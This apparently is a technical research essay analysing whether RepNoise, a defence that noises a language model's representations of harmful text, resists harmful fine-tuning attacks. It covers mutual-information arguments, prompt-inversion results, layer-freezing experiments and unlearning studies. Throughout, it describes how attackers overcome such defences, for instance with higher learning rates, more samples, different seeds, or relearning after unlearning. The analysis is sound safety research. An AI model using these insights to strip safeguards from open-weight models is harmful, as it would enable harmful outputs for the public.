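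A control in the original RepNoise paper suggests that missing features don't fully explain its results. Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama model with randomly initialised weights, which had no learned features. After 10,000 samples, its harmfulness score was between 0.82 and 0.86, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.12 and 0.13. If RepNoise resisted only because it lacked the features for harmful text, the random model should have resisted at least as well. Rosati and colleagues do not consider the random model a useful control, because with enough examples it learns to mimic the harmful text in the dataset. But the RepNoise model was trained on the same examples at the same learning rates and did not learn even to mimic them, so something about its starting weights must have made training harder than starting from scratch.

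## The objection that the input still carries the information

An attacker who fine-tunes a released model supplies a dataset that pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and no defence of the model can change that dataset. If the activations have lost information about the answers, the attacker restores it by training on these pairs.

RepNoise may not remove any information that relearning would have to restore. If no two prompts X produce the same activations Z, then Z identifies the prompt, so I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y), which RepNoise can't change.

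### An older argument about grammar

The same argument came up earlier in research on probes, when people were training them on language models to find out how much grammar the models had learned. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, asked what such a probe could find in BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Let S be the sentence and T a grammatical label, such as noun or verb. BERT computes its vectors from S, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about T than S does. If every sentence has its own vectors, some function also turns the vectors back into S, and the inequality applies in the other direction:

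I(S;T) ≥ I(BERT(S);T) ≥ I(S;T)

BERT's vectors must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This would be true even if BERT had learned no grammar. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in the vectors makes no sense if mutual information is the measure.

They assumed that every sentence has its own vectors, because two sentences are infinitely unlikely to have exactly the same vectors in a continuous space. In a footnote, they set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

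### Different prompts, different activations

For decoder-only transformers, the type that includes Llama, this assumption of injectivity is now a theorem. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) considers models with any finite vocabulary and any limit on prompt length, trained from random weights for any finite number of steps. It proves that, with probability one, any two different prompts produce different final activations at the last token, the position from which the model predicts the next token.

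The proof relies on every part of the network being a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a line on a page has no area. The squared distance between the activations of any two different prompts is a function of this kind, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights where it isn't zero. The set of weights that give both prompts the same activations therefore has no volume, so random starting weights have zero probability of being in it.

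Training doesn't concentrate a spread of possible starting weights on the collisions. A step of gradient descent is also real-analytic, and outside a set of zero volume, it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it to zero volume.

It follows that I(X;Z) = H(X) and I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Both equalities hold even at random initialization, so by this measure an untrained network's activations contain as much information about the answer to a harmful question as those of the most capable trained model.

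This weakens both RepNoise's formal claim and the objection. If mutual information is the same in a model that has learned nothing and one that has learned everything, its presence after noising can't show that relearning will be easy.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and compared all 5 billion pairs in each model. They found no collisions, which they defined as two sets of activations less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected were snippets of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts, which gives about 343 billion pairs for the small Gemma 3 model, and again found no collisions.

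One of their tests resembles the case of a model that refuses everything. They put 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so the next word was always "dog". The last token's activations still differed for every passage.

### Does the theorem cover a noised model?

The theorem has assumptions that the main RepNoise experiments meet only in part.

| Assumption | Llama 2 after RepNoise |
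|---|---|
| Every component is real-analytic | Holds for its activation function, SwiGLU |
| The model learns a vector for each absolute position | Fails: Llama 2 encodes relative positions inside its attention blocks |
| Training starts from random weights | Holds indirectly, since Llama 2 itself started from random weights |
| Training uses plain gradient descent | Fails in pre-training, which used a version of Adam and clipped large gradients |
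| The loss is cross-entropy | Fails: RepNoise adds the noise loss and takes a logarithm |

The missing position vectors create an exception. Without them, a prompt that repeats a single token has the same final activations however many times the token appears, because attention averages identical vectors. Llama 2 normally avoids this because each text begins with a special marker. For other prompts, the proof needs a new example of weights that give them different activations, which shouldn't be hard to construct.

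The change of loss matters less, because Gaussian kernels and the logarithm of a positive average are both real-analytic. With such a loss, gradient descent could flatten whole regions of weight space only at finitely many learning rates.

The optimiser is a larger gap, because the argument uses the update formula for plain gradient descent and Adam's is more complicated. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and, in an idealised form, to Adam. The guarantee still does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates.

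So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a noised Llama 2. But I(X;Z) would fall below H(X) only if training made different inputs produce identical activations, and nothing in RepNoise makes that likely. The noise loss as implemented even rewards keeping the activations of different harmful texts apart.

A defender could force a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues describe a more drastic version and find that it may achieve nothing. A layer computes Z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the features from the layers below. The defender sets W to zero and b to a constant, so every prompt gives the same Z and I(Z;Y) is zero. But φ(x) is unchanged, so W still gets a useful gradient, as the encoder did in the earlier two-weight network. In the simplest case,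 the model gets every answer right after one step of gradient descent.

### The route past the noised blocks

In RepNoise, too, each layer receives a good deal of information from earlier layers. The noise loss targets only what the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. Even if the defence succeeded completely and every feed-forward block gave a constant output on harmful answers, the stream would still contain the current token's embedding. The attention blocks would still add information about earlier tokens, including the question tokens, which the mask protects from noise.

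The injectivity proof uses a network much like this one. To separate two prompts that differ somewhere before the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the feed-forward blocks to zero and rely on the embeddings and a single attention head, so feed-forward outputs aren't needed to tell prompts apart. Nikolaou and colleagues also see a conflict with information bottleneck theory, since a network that preserves its input along the residual stream can't be learning purely by compressing it layer by layer.

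But if the outputs of all 32 feed-forward blocks in a defended model looked like independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 in each coordinate, and a much smaller embedding would be hard to pick out. However, this "noise" is a fixed function of the text, so later layers could learn to cancel it. The attacker could also scale down the blocks that produce it, though this would weaken whatever else those blocks do.

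### Rounding

Computers store activations with limited precision, so two prompts could share the same activations in practice even when the exact values differ. For example, between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, can represent only whole numbers, so 200 and 200.3 both become 200. A small difference between prompts can be rounded away when a layer adds it to something large. Shrinking the activations alone doesn't have this effect, because the format is as precise for small numbers as for large ones, relative to their size.

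In ordinary models, rounding has to be severe before it causes collisions. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit ones, mostly in deeper layers. Longer contexts and coarser rounding reduced the separation between the prompts that were hardest to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit numbers, but they rounded the weights rather than the activations, which is a much gentler test.

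The SipIt algorithm recovers prompts from activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations there. On GPT-2, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also made no errors on versions of Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights.

None of these models were noised, and noising could leave smaller gaps between prompts. But rounding would erase the difference between two texts completely only if their residual streams agreed, after rounding, in all 4,096 coordinates at every token that later layers can read. Rounding is a better reply when a defence pushes the activations close together, as the stated version of the noise loss would.

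An attacker wrote the prompt and so doesn't need to recover it, but these experiments also show how much the time needed to extract information depends on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a search that chooses each token only after a long optimisation. With their most thorough settings, they recovered 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly. On a shared set of 100 prompts, those settings took 30.6 seconds per token, 47 times as long as SipIt's 0.65 seconds, even though the activations contained the same information.

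### Information that is present but hard to use

Defenders of RepNoise can concede that the information is still there and argue that noising makes it hard to use. Pimentel and colleagues saw the need for this distinction when they compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about grammar, but the best probes for Turkish extracted 0.13 bits more about parts of speech from fastText because they had limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future research define ease of extraction properly.

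Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Choose a class of predictors, V. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the class achieves from Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest that any achieves without it. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the mutual information. If V is smaller, the usable information may be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains full information about the sender's plans but is almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same point to networks, where a layer may encode the answer too nonlinearly for a simple predictor to find.

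A small cipher shows how this works. Suppose the answer is "heat" or "mix" with equal probability, written as 1 and −1. A layer outputs two numbers. The first is a key, which is 1 or −1 depending on something irrelevant, such as whether the prompt has an even number of words. The second is the key multiplied by the answer. Neither number alone helps predict the answer, but multiplying them together gives it exactly, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit.

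| Predictor | What it reads | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The two numbers | 0 bits |
| Probe with a hidden layer | The two numbers | 1 bit |
| Linear probe | Their product | 1 bit |

In the last row, usable information violates the data processing inequality. Multiplying the two numbers can't create mutual information, but it does create information that a linear probe can use. This is a problem for RepNoise, because a loss of mutual information at one layer limits every later layer, but layer 6 can still decrypt information that is barely usable at layer 5.

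Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, though. Xu and colleagues prove that a sample gives a reliable estimate of it if the class of predictors isn't too complex.

Usable information measures how well the best predictor in a class performs, but not how hard that predictor is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for that difficulty. They count the bits that a sender who knows the answers must transmit so that a receiver who has only the activations can recover every answer. The count includes the bits needed to describe the rule that connects activations to answers.

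In the earlier example of 1,024 prompts on a bell curve, the sender needs about 11 bits if the "heat" prompts are all on one side, ten to say where the dividing line is and one to say which side is "heat". If the prompts are in random order, no short rule exists, and the sender needs nearly 1 bit for each prompt, more than 1,000 in total. I(Z;Y) is 1 bit per prompt in both cases.

One of Voita and Titov's two methods comes close to measuring how much data a probe needs to learn. The sender transmits a small first batch of answers in full. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on that batch, use them to encode the next batch in fewer bits, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The total message is shorter when the probe learns from few examples.

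They tried this on ELMo, an earlier language model, with real parts of speech and with random labels they had assigned to each word. Using the first layer, the probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the random ones, which makes the two tasks look similar. But the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits, so the random labels were learnable but took far more effort to learn.

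This idea can be used to repair the RepNoise claim. The repaired claim is that noising leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged but scrambles the activations, so that any decoder needs a long description and many examples. The ascent loss and the noise loss, which pulls activations unsystematically, could plausibly scramble them in this way.

### An attacker who retrains every layer

Usable information and description length both assume fixed activations, but an attacker can change them. Unlike someone who intercepts an encrypted message and has only the ciphertext, an attacker who downloads a model has the plaintext, because the prompt is in the dataset, and can also retrain the layer that does the encrypting. In the miniature cipher, this attacker could train the layer to output the answer directly, without needing the key.

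We can state this objection in terms of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that models fine-tuned with no frozen parameters are also a valid class of predictors. These models take the text as input, so the relevant quantity is I_V(X→Y). The class V contains every setting of the weights that the architecture allows. Noising only moves the model from one member of V to another, so it doesn't change the usable information.

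To make the defence matter again, we have to restrict V to the weights that an attacker can reach from the released model in, say, 1,000 steps. Noising may well reduce usable information in that sense. But low usable information then just means that the attacker's loss is still high after 1,000 steps, so the claim that it slows relearning is more or less true by definition and doesn't explain the resistance.

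Measuring usable information on fixed activations avoids the circularity, but it can't determine the speed of relearning either. Rosati and colleagues point out that an attention head multiplies two sets of weights, called queries and keys, to determine which tokens it reads. If we multiply the queries by some number and divide the keys by it, the model's output and every activation in the residual stream stay the same, and so does every probe result and description length computed from those activations. But gradient descent takes a different path, because the change makes training faster in one set of weights and slower in the other.

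In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, rescaling of this kind raised the median number of steps needed to reach 60 per cent training accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 125 to 225. Rosati and colleagues use this example to argue against mutual information, but it counts equally against any measure that depends only on the activations.

The repaired claim could still hold as a rule of thumb if models with scrambled activations are usually slow to retrain. That would need experimental evidence, since it no longer follows from the mathematics.

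### What the defence has to leave in place

If noising did remove everything useful about a harmful task, the model would be like one that had never learned it. That may not slow an attacker much, since language models learn new tasks quickly. In the RepNoise paper, for example, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on ViGGO, a harmless task of writing sentences about video games from structured data. Its score on a measure of word overlap with the reference text rose from 0.20 to 0.83 in one pass through the data, compared with 0.19 to 0.83 for the undefended model.

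To remain trainable on harmless tasks, the defended model must keep its grammar, its general knowledge and its ability to follow a question, and an answer about picking pockets uses all of them. The defender can noise the features that harmful and harmless answers share, which damages the model, or leave them for the attacker to reuse. *Removing Information Content* similarly argues that a model can contain no information about a particular harmful dataset and still have learned features from safe text that support the same task.

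A little fine-tuning can bring back a capability after unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen material from a model. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that tries to make a model forget everything outside one chosen domain. After the model was fine-tuned on only 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, attacks on it succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The method also needed the general ability of a pre-trained model as its starting point, because training a randomly initialised model on the material to be kept didn't work.

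*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, likewise found that fine-tuning on harmless text partly reversed the forgetting, and that text with more overlap with the forgotten material reversed more of it. General college biology, for example, overlaps more with hazardous biology than filler text does.

The harmless examples in *BLUR* didn't contain the forgotten answers, so the models must have had them all along. The unlearning methods had only hidden the knowledge, and a method that destroyed it might resist relearning better. But *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* gives another reason to doubt that forgetting adds much resistance. Rosati and colleagues found that none of the unlearning methods they tested could prevent relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. They also applied SpecDef, their own curvature-based defence, to a model with and without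 prior unlearning, and the unlearning made hardly any difference to resistance.

RepNoise itself held up better than this in its original tests. The defended model was fine-tuned on five harmless tasks and attacked after each one with 1,000 harmful examples. For four tasks, the harmfulness score after the attack was 0.08 or lower, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 for undefended models that had gone through the same steps. After the fifth, CACAPO, it rose to 0.27, and the paper acknowledges that further harmless training might undo the defence. So a model can keep its language and general knowledge and still resist some attacks. The objection proves that relearning is possible, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't establish how many steps relearning takes.

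The objection also assumes that the attacker's data contain everything the attacker wants. This is reasonable for BeaverTails, where a model can score as harmful just by answering in the style of the examples, but less so for specialist knowledge. For example, answers about picking pockets contain no chemistry, so an attacker who trains on a thousand of them and then asks about explosives depends on what the model has already learned.

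An information-theoretic argument does work for the weights. The attacked model's weights are computed from the released weights, the attacker's data and some randomness. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about a set of facts than the released weights and the data contain together. If a defence erased those facts from the weights, fine-tuning on data that lacks them couldn't bring them back, however long it ran. The attacker would have to find the facts elsewhere and add them to the dataset. RepNoise doesn't measure how much information the weights contain about such facts, and low information in the activations on one set of harmful answers wouldn't show that the weights had lost them.

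## Why noising only the late layers is said to fail

Rosati and colleagues conjecture that RepNoise works because it reduces information about harmfulness at every layer, whereas weaker defences mostly change the last few. Roughly, early layers turn text into features and late layers turn those features into words. A defence that damages only the late layers leaves the features intact, so an attacker only has to retrain the last few layers to use them.

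The data processing inequality seems to support this argument, since later layers can't recover information lost at an earlier one. But it also implies that noising a single early layer would be enough, so noising every layer needs a different justification.

### Wrappers and bypasses

The idea draws on earlier studies of what fine-tuning does inside a network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. In one task, they fine-tuned a model that could count one letter in a string to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the training data, so the model could count the old letter and add a constant. In cases like this, the old ability usually survived under a thin "wrapper", which was often in the latter half of the network.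 Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few more steps, could restore the old behaviour.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to avoid toxic text using pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. The model's toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21, but its weights barely changed. The vectors that promote toxic words remained, and the model had learned a small offset that shifted its activations away from triggering them.

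However, that offset was spread across the layers. The result supports the claim that safety training bypasses harmful features, but not that the bypass is near the top of the network.

More recent work better fits the view that unlearning mainly changes the late layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's activations on the same text before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply.

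Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the read-out directly in *TULIP*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about fictitious authors, and another copy on the same data with some of the authors left out. The second copy predicted 61 per cent of the answer tokens about the missing authors. When they replaced the second copy's activation vector at the current token and a chosen layer with the corresponding vector from the first copy, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

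Swapping the vector would trivially work at the last layer, but it already worked at intermediate layers, at a depth that varied widely between inputs. The upper layers of a model that had never seen the facts could still read them out. So an attacker could probably repair a damaged read-out with text unrelated to the facts a defender wants to hide.

### What the inequality predicts

This example uses a three-layer network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's activations. In the cleaner toy dataset, where each prompt determines its word, the prompt carries 1 bit about the word. The table shows how much of that bit remains at each layer if noising works perfectly.

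| Layers noised | I(Z₁;Y) | I(Z₂;Y) | I(Z₃;Y) | Layers the attacker has to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Last only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| First only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |

Noising only the last layer leaves the whole bit in Z₂, so retraining the third layer can recover it. But noising only the first layer removes as much information as noising all three. If information were all that mattered, someone defending Llama 2 could thoroughly noise one early layer and leave the other 31 unchanged.

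One possible reply is that the residual stream carries the text past each noised block, so later blocks can recompute what an early block no longer supplies. That is a reason to noise every block, but the inequality doesn't support it, because the inequality doesn't hold for the outputs of individual blocks.

### The cost of repairing several layers

A better reply looks at the last column of the table, where the attacker has more to repair if the defender has damaged more layers. The earlier network with three weights in a row can show whether this slows training:

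ŷ = w₁·w₂·w₃·x

The hidden activations are Z₁ = w₁x and Z₂ = w₂w₁x. The target, the halfway point, the units of time and the rough imitation of Adam are the same as before.

| w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | I(Z₁;Y) | I(Z₂;Y) | Time to halfway | Steps to halfway, Adam-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | about 300 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.7 | about 560 |
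| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | about 1,000 | about 790 |

In this network, setting the first weight to zero removes all the information from both hidden layers, while setting the last to zero removes none. But the attacker needs exactly the same time to undo either change, because the loss depends only on the product of the weights.

Damaging more weights slows training a great deal, which is a reason to damage every layer. As before, though, the delay comes from the small weights, not from missing information.

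Adam-like steps again remove most of the delay. A transformer's residual stream also lets gradients bypass weak layers, so the delay is unlikely to multiply with depth as it does here.

### Reading Llama 2 layer by layer

To test how deep the defence reaches in the small Llama 2 chat model, Rosati and colleagues measured the distance, at each layer, between a defended model's weights and those of an undefended model after a harmful attack. They compared RepNoise with their "adversarial loss", which omits the noise loss and only raises the error on harmful text while keeping it low on harmless text. The distance was largest in the last layers with the adversarial loss and more uniform across layers with RepNoise.

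They acknowledge they can't be certain what these changes mean. RepNoise applies its losses at every layer, so it would probably spread its changes across the layers whether or not it removed any information. Lee and colleagues' experiment also shows that tiny changes to the weights can alter behaviour considerably, so how far the weights move is a poor guide to what a model has lost.

Rosati and colleagues also applied the language-model head to each layer's activations to measure how probable harmful and harmless text samples were at that layer. The adversarial loss made harmful text less probable mostly towards the last layer, while RepNoise did so fairly evenly at all depths. This evidence is close to circular, because RepNoise's layer-wise ascent loss trains the model to lower the probability of harmful text by this same measure.

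An attacker isn't limited to the original head, and a different decoder might still find the harmful text. Kim and colleagues compared the original head with two read-outs that had received extra training. They suspect that the trained read-outs can predict a word before the model has finished forming it.

The even drop in probability was also reversible. Rosati and colleagues beat RepNoise with an attack that used 10,000 samples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the highest rate in their main tests. Afterwards, the probabilities at each layer looked much like those of an undefended model after an attack, so whatever RepNoise had changed in the early layers did not prevent the reversal.

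The ablations, which remove one part of the defence at a time, are more informative. Together with the main results, they can be used to compare defences that apply the ascent loss only at the output with those that apply it at every layer. The scores measure harmfulness after an attack.

| Noise loss | Ascent loss | 1,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
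| None | Output only | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| None | Every layer | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Every layer | Output only | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Every layer | Every layer | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

(The paper labels the third row "w layer-wise", but the caption and discussion indicate that it means "without". The first row is the adversarial loss, which may differ from the others in further details, such as masking.)

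Applying the ascent loss at every layer helped against all three attacks, with or without noise. Noising every layer while applying the ascent loss only at the output gave little protection. Depth seems to matter mainly for the ascent loss, but the information-theoretic argument was meant to explain the noise loss.

### The freezing experiment

To test the depth conjecture, Rosati and colleagues ran RepNoise again while keeping some of the weights fixed, and then attacked the resulting models.

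| Weights frozen during the defence | 1,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 samples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence applied | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Language-model head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

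Freezing layers 0–10 keeps their activations identical to the original model's, and the defence then fails against all three attacks, as the depth argument predicts.

Freezing layers 20–31 makes almost no difference, so the defence evidently does not have to retrain every layer. The frozen layers' activations can still change, because they receive different inputs from the layers below. This result fits the prediction that early removal is enough.

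The result for layers 10–20 doesn't fit that prediction. With those layers frozen, RepNoise could still change layers 0–9, so it could have removed the information early. Yet the resulting model failed against two of the three attacks.

Freezing layers limits how much the defence can train, as well as where. The three large groups contain 11 or 12 layers each, so the amount of frozen weight can't explain why their results differ so much. But early weights affect more of the loss. A noise loss at layer 25 also trains layer 5, because the activations at layer 25 depend on it. The first layer's weights receive gradients from the noise and ascent losses at all 32 layers, while the last layer's weights receive them only from the losses at that layer. Freezing the early layers would therefore weaken the defence more than freezing the late ones, even if removing information played no part in the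 defence.

The frozen versions may also have needed different settings. Rosati and colleagues chose the settings for the full defence after a long search, and doubling its learning rate raised the score after a strong attack from 0.12 to 0.74. A similar search might have found a better defence with the early layers frozen.

Freezing only the last layer raised the score to 0.67 in one attack, but freezing it together with the eleven layers before it gave 0.13. It's hard to see how depth could explain this. Chance is a likelier explanation, since changing only the random seed can also make an attack on RepNoise succeed. The three scores in each row also appear to come from a single defended model, so they aren't independent tests of where to place the defence.

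Even the clearest result is odd, because under the weakest attack the model with layers 0–10 frozen scored 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. If the defence had only left the early features intact, the attacker should have done about as well as without any defence, not much better. A model that Rosati and colleagues had trained further to refuse these questions scored 0.75 under the same attack. Perhaps extra training on safe answers to the attacker's questions makes a model easier for an attacker to retrain, for reasons unrelated to depth.

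### Evidence from unlearning

Tests on image classifiers more clearly support the claim that late changes are easy to reverse. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) spent 6.2 seconds retraining only the last layer of a classifier so that it stopped recognising one class of pictures. The model did very well on standard tests of forgetting, which measure only outputs, although every earlier layer was unchanged.

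To detect what such tests miss, Jeon and colleagues estimated how much information each layer's activations contain about whether a picture belongs to the forgotten class. From each layer's estimate they subtracted the estimate for a model retrained without that class, then added up the differences and divided the total by the same total for the original model. A score of 0 means the unlearned model holds no more of this information than the retrained one, and a score of 1 means it holds as much as the original.

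They then froze everything except the last layer, replaced that layer with an untrained one, and trained it on 2 per cent of the data. Accuracy on the forgotten class reached at most 41 per cent for the model retrained without that class, but exceeded 82 per cent for three unlearning methods with scores between 0.83 and 1.01.

This is the short read-out described in the depth argument. But the test kept the lower layers frozen, so it can't show how well early removal would withstand an attacker who retrains the whole network.

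The same study suggests that a defender may not have to change the earliest layers. It includes two methods that change only the last k layers. EU-k retrains them from scratch, and CF-k continues training them on the data to be kept.

| Model and data | EU-5 | EU-10 | CF-5 | CF-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | −0.35 | 0.68 | −0.06 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

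In Jeon and colleagues' results, changing ten layers instead of five brought three of the four scores below zero or close to it, even though the earliest layers kept their original weights. This is probably because early layers detect general features, such as edges and textures, which help to distinguish a class even in a network never trained on it. Late-only removal failed when it changed only the last few layers, but it could match full retraining on this measure without changing the earliest ones. The exception is CF-10 on ImageNet, where the ten layers make up a much smaller share of the network.

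Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes on language models' residual streams after each layer. After unlearning, the probes could still identify which examples the model was supposed to have forgotten. This measures information about membership in the forgotten set, not about the forgotten answers. Goel and colleagues made their estimates in bits using only the final hidden layer and left a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

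RMU, one of the methods they tested, comes close to noising a single early region. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) explains that RMU trains some of the lower layers to output a fixed noise vector whenever a prompt contains hazardous concepts. On a Llama model, Goel and colleagues found that RMU left 0.08 bits of membership information at the final layer, compared with 0.41 for gradient ascent and 0.002 for a model retrained without the data. Noise in the lower layers coincided with little information at the final layer, as the inequality would suggest.

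Low information in the late layers doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning, though. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few benign samples reversed unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to RMU moving activations mostly along the directions in which they vary most, and argues that such changes are easy to reverse. It proposes changing activations along the other directions instead, so two defences acting at the same layer could differ in how well they last.

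Most studies of where unlearning works best suggest that early layers are a poor target. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that updating only layers 1–4 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave the least effective forgetting and the largest loss of general ability, while updating mostly middle and late layers did much better. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also got worse results from earlier layers, which it describes as holding concepts shared by the forgotten and retained material. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) found signs that early layers carry less information about toxicity than late ones.

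Very late layers can be a poor choice too. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) applied RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33, found that unlearning was unstable at layer 33, and recommended layer 22. *KUDA* (2026) also found that using deeper layers did not reliably help, and favoured a set of consecutive layers.

These comparisons measure forgetting and general ability, not the number of steps an attacker needs, so they don't contradict the freezing experiment. Removing information from an early layer could hurt general ability and still slow relearning. However, RepNoise's probes for harmfulness performed very poorly in the early layers, even in the undefended model. If those layers held little readable information about harmfulness to begin with, removing it probably doesn't explain why they mattered so much.

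Kim and colleagues' results suggest a better reason to cover many layers. Their method removes the part of an activation that points towards the forgotten word. It worked best when applied, for each input, at the layer where the word first became consistently readable. When it was applied earlier, later layers could rebuild the word, and when it was applied later, it damaged the general read-out. Rebuilding the word doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because removing one direction leaves plenty of information in the others. The best layer differed between inputs, so a defence confined to any single layer would act too early on some harmful text and too late on other text.

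## Whether the information removed predicts resistance

If removing information about harmful text slows relearning, then models that keep less of it should resist harmful fine-tuning for longer. Rosati and colleagues didn't measure I(Z;Y), so they couldn't test this directly. But they measured how well a simple classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless text using the activations of two RepNoise models, and the model that had lost more of this information was less resistant.

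### Six attacks on Llama 2

The main experiment used the small Llama 2 chat model and 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails. After defending the model, Rosati and colleagues attacked it with 1,000 or 10,000 of the same examples, at three learning rates, in one pass through the data. They call this the best case for the defence, because the defender already has the attacker's data. They then scored each attacked model's answers to 300 new questions.

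| Attack | Undefended | Random weights | Extra safety training | Adversarial loss | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 samples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 samples, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
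| 10,000 samples, 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 samples, 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

RepNoise scored 0.08 in the weakest attack and between 0.10 and 0.13 in the other five. No other defence did well in all six. Security Vectors, which works only if the defender controls the attacker's training run, scored 0.07 in the weakest attack but 0.66 in the strongest.

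The result didn't depend on the defender having the attacker's exact examples. In another test, Rosati and colleagues withheld five types of harm from the defence and then attacked with each of them. RepNoise scored 0.14 at most, compared with at least 0.40 for the undefended model. (It did fail against harmful questions from a different dataset.)

### What the score measures

Rosati and colleagues scored harmfulness with DeBERTaV3-xsmall, a small language model they trained on about 330,000 labelled questions and answers from BeaverTails. It had an F1 score of 0.87, a measure that combines how many of the harmful answers it flags with how often the answers it flags are harmful.

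As a check, GPT-4o mini rated answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The average rating was 1.23 for the original model, 4.27 for the undefended model after the strongest attack, and 1.81 for RepNoise after the same attack. The two measures ranked individual answers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.77.

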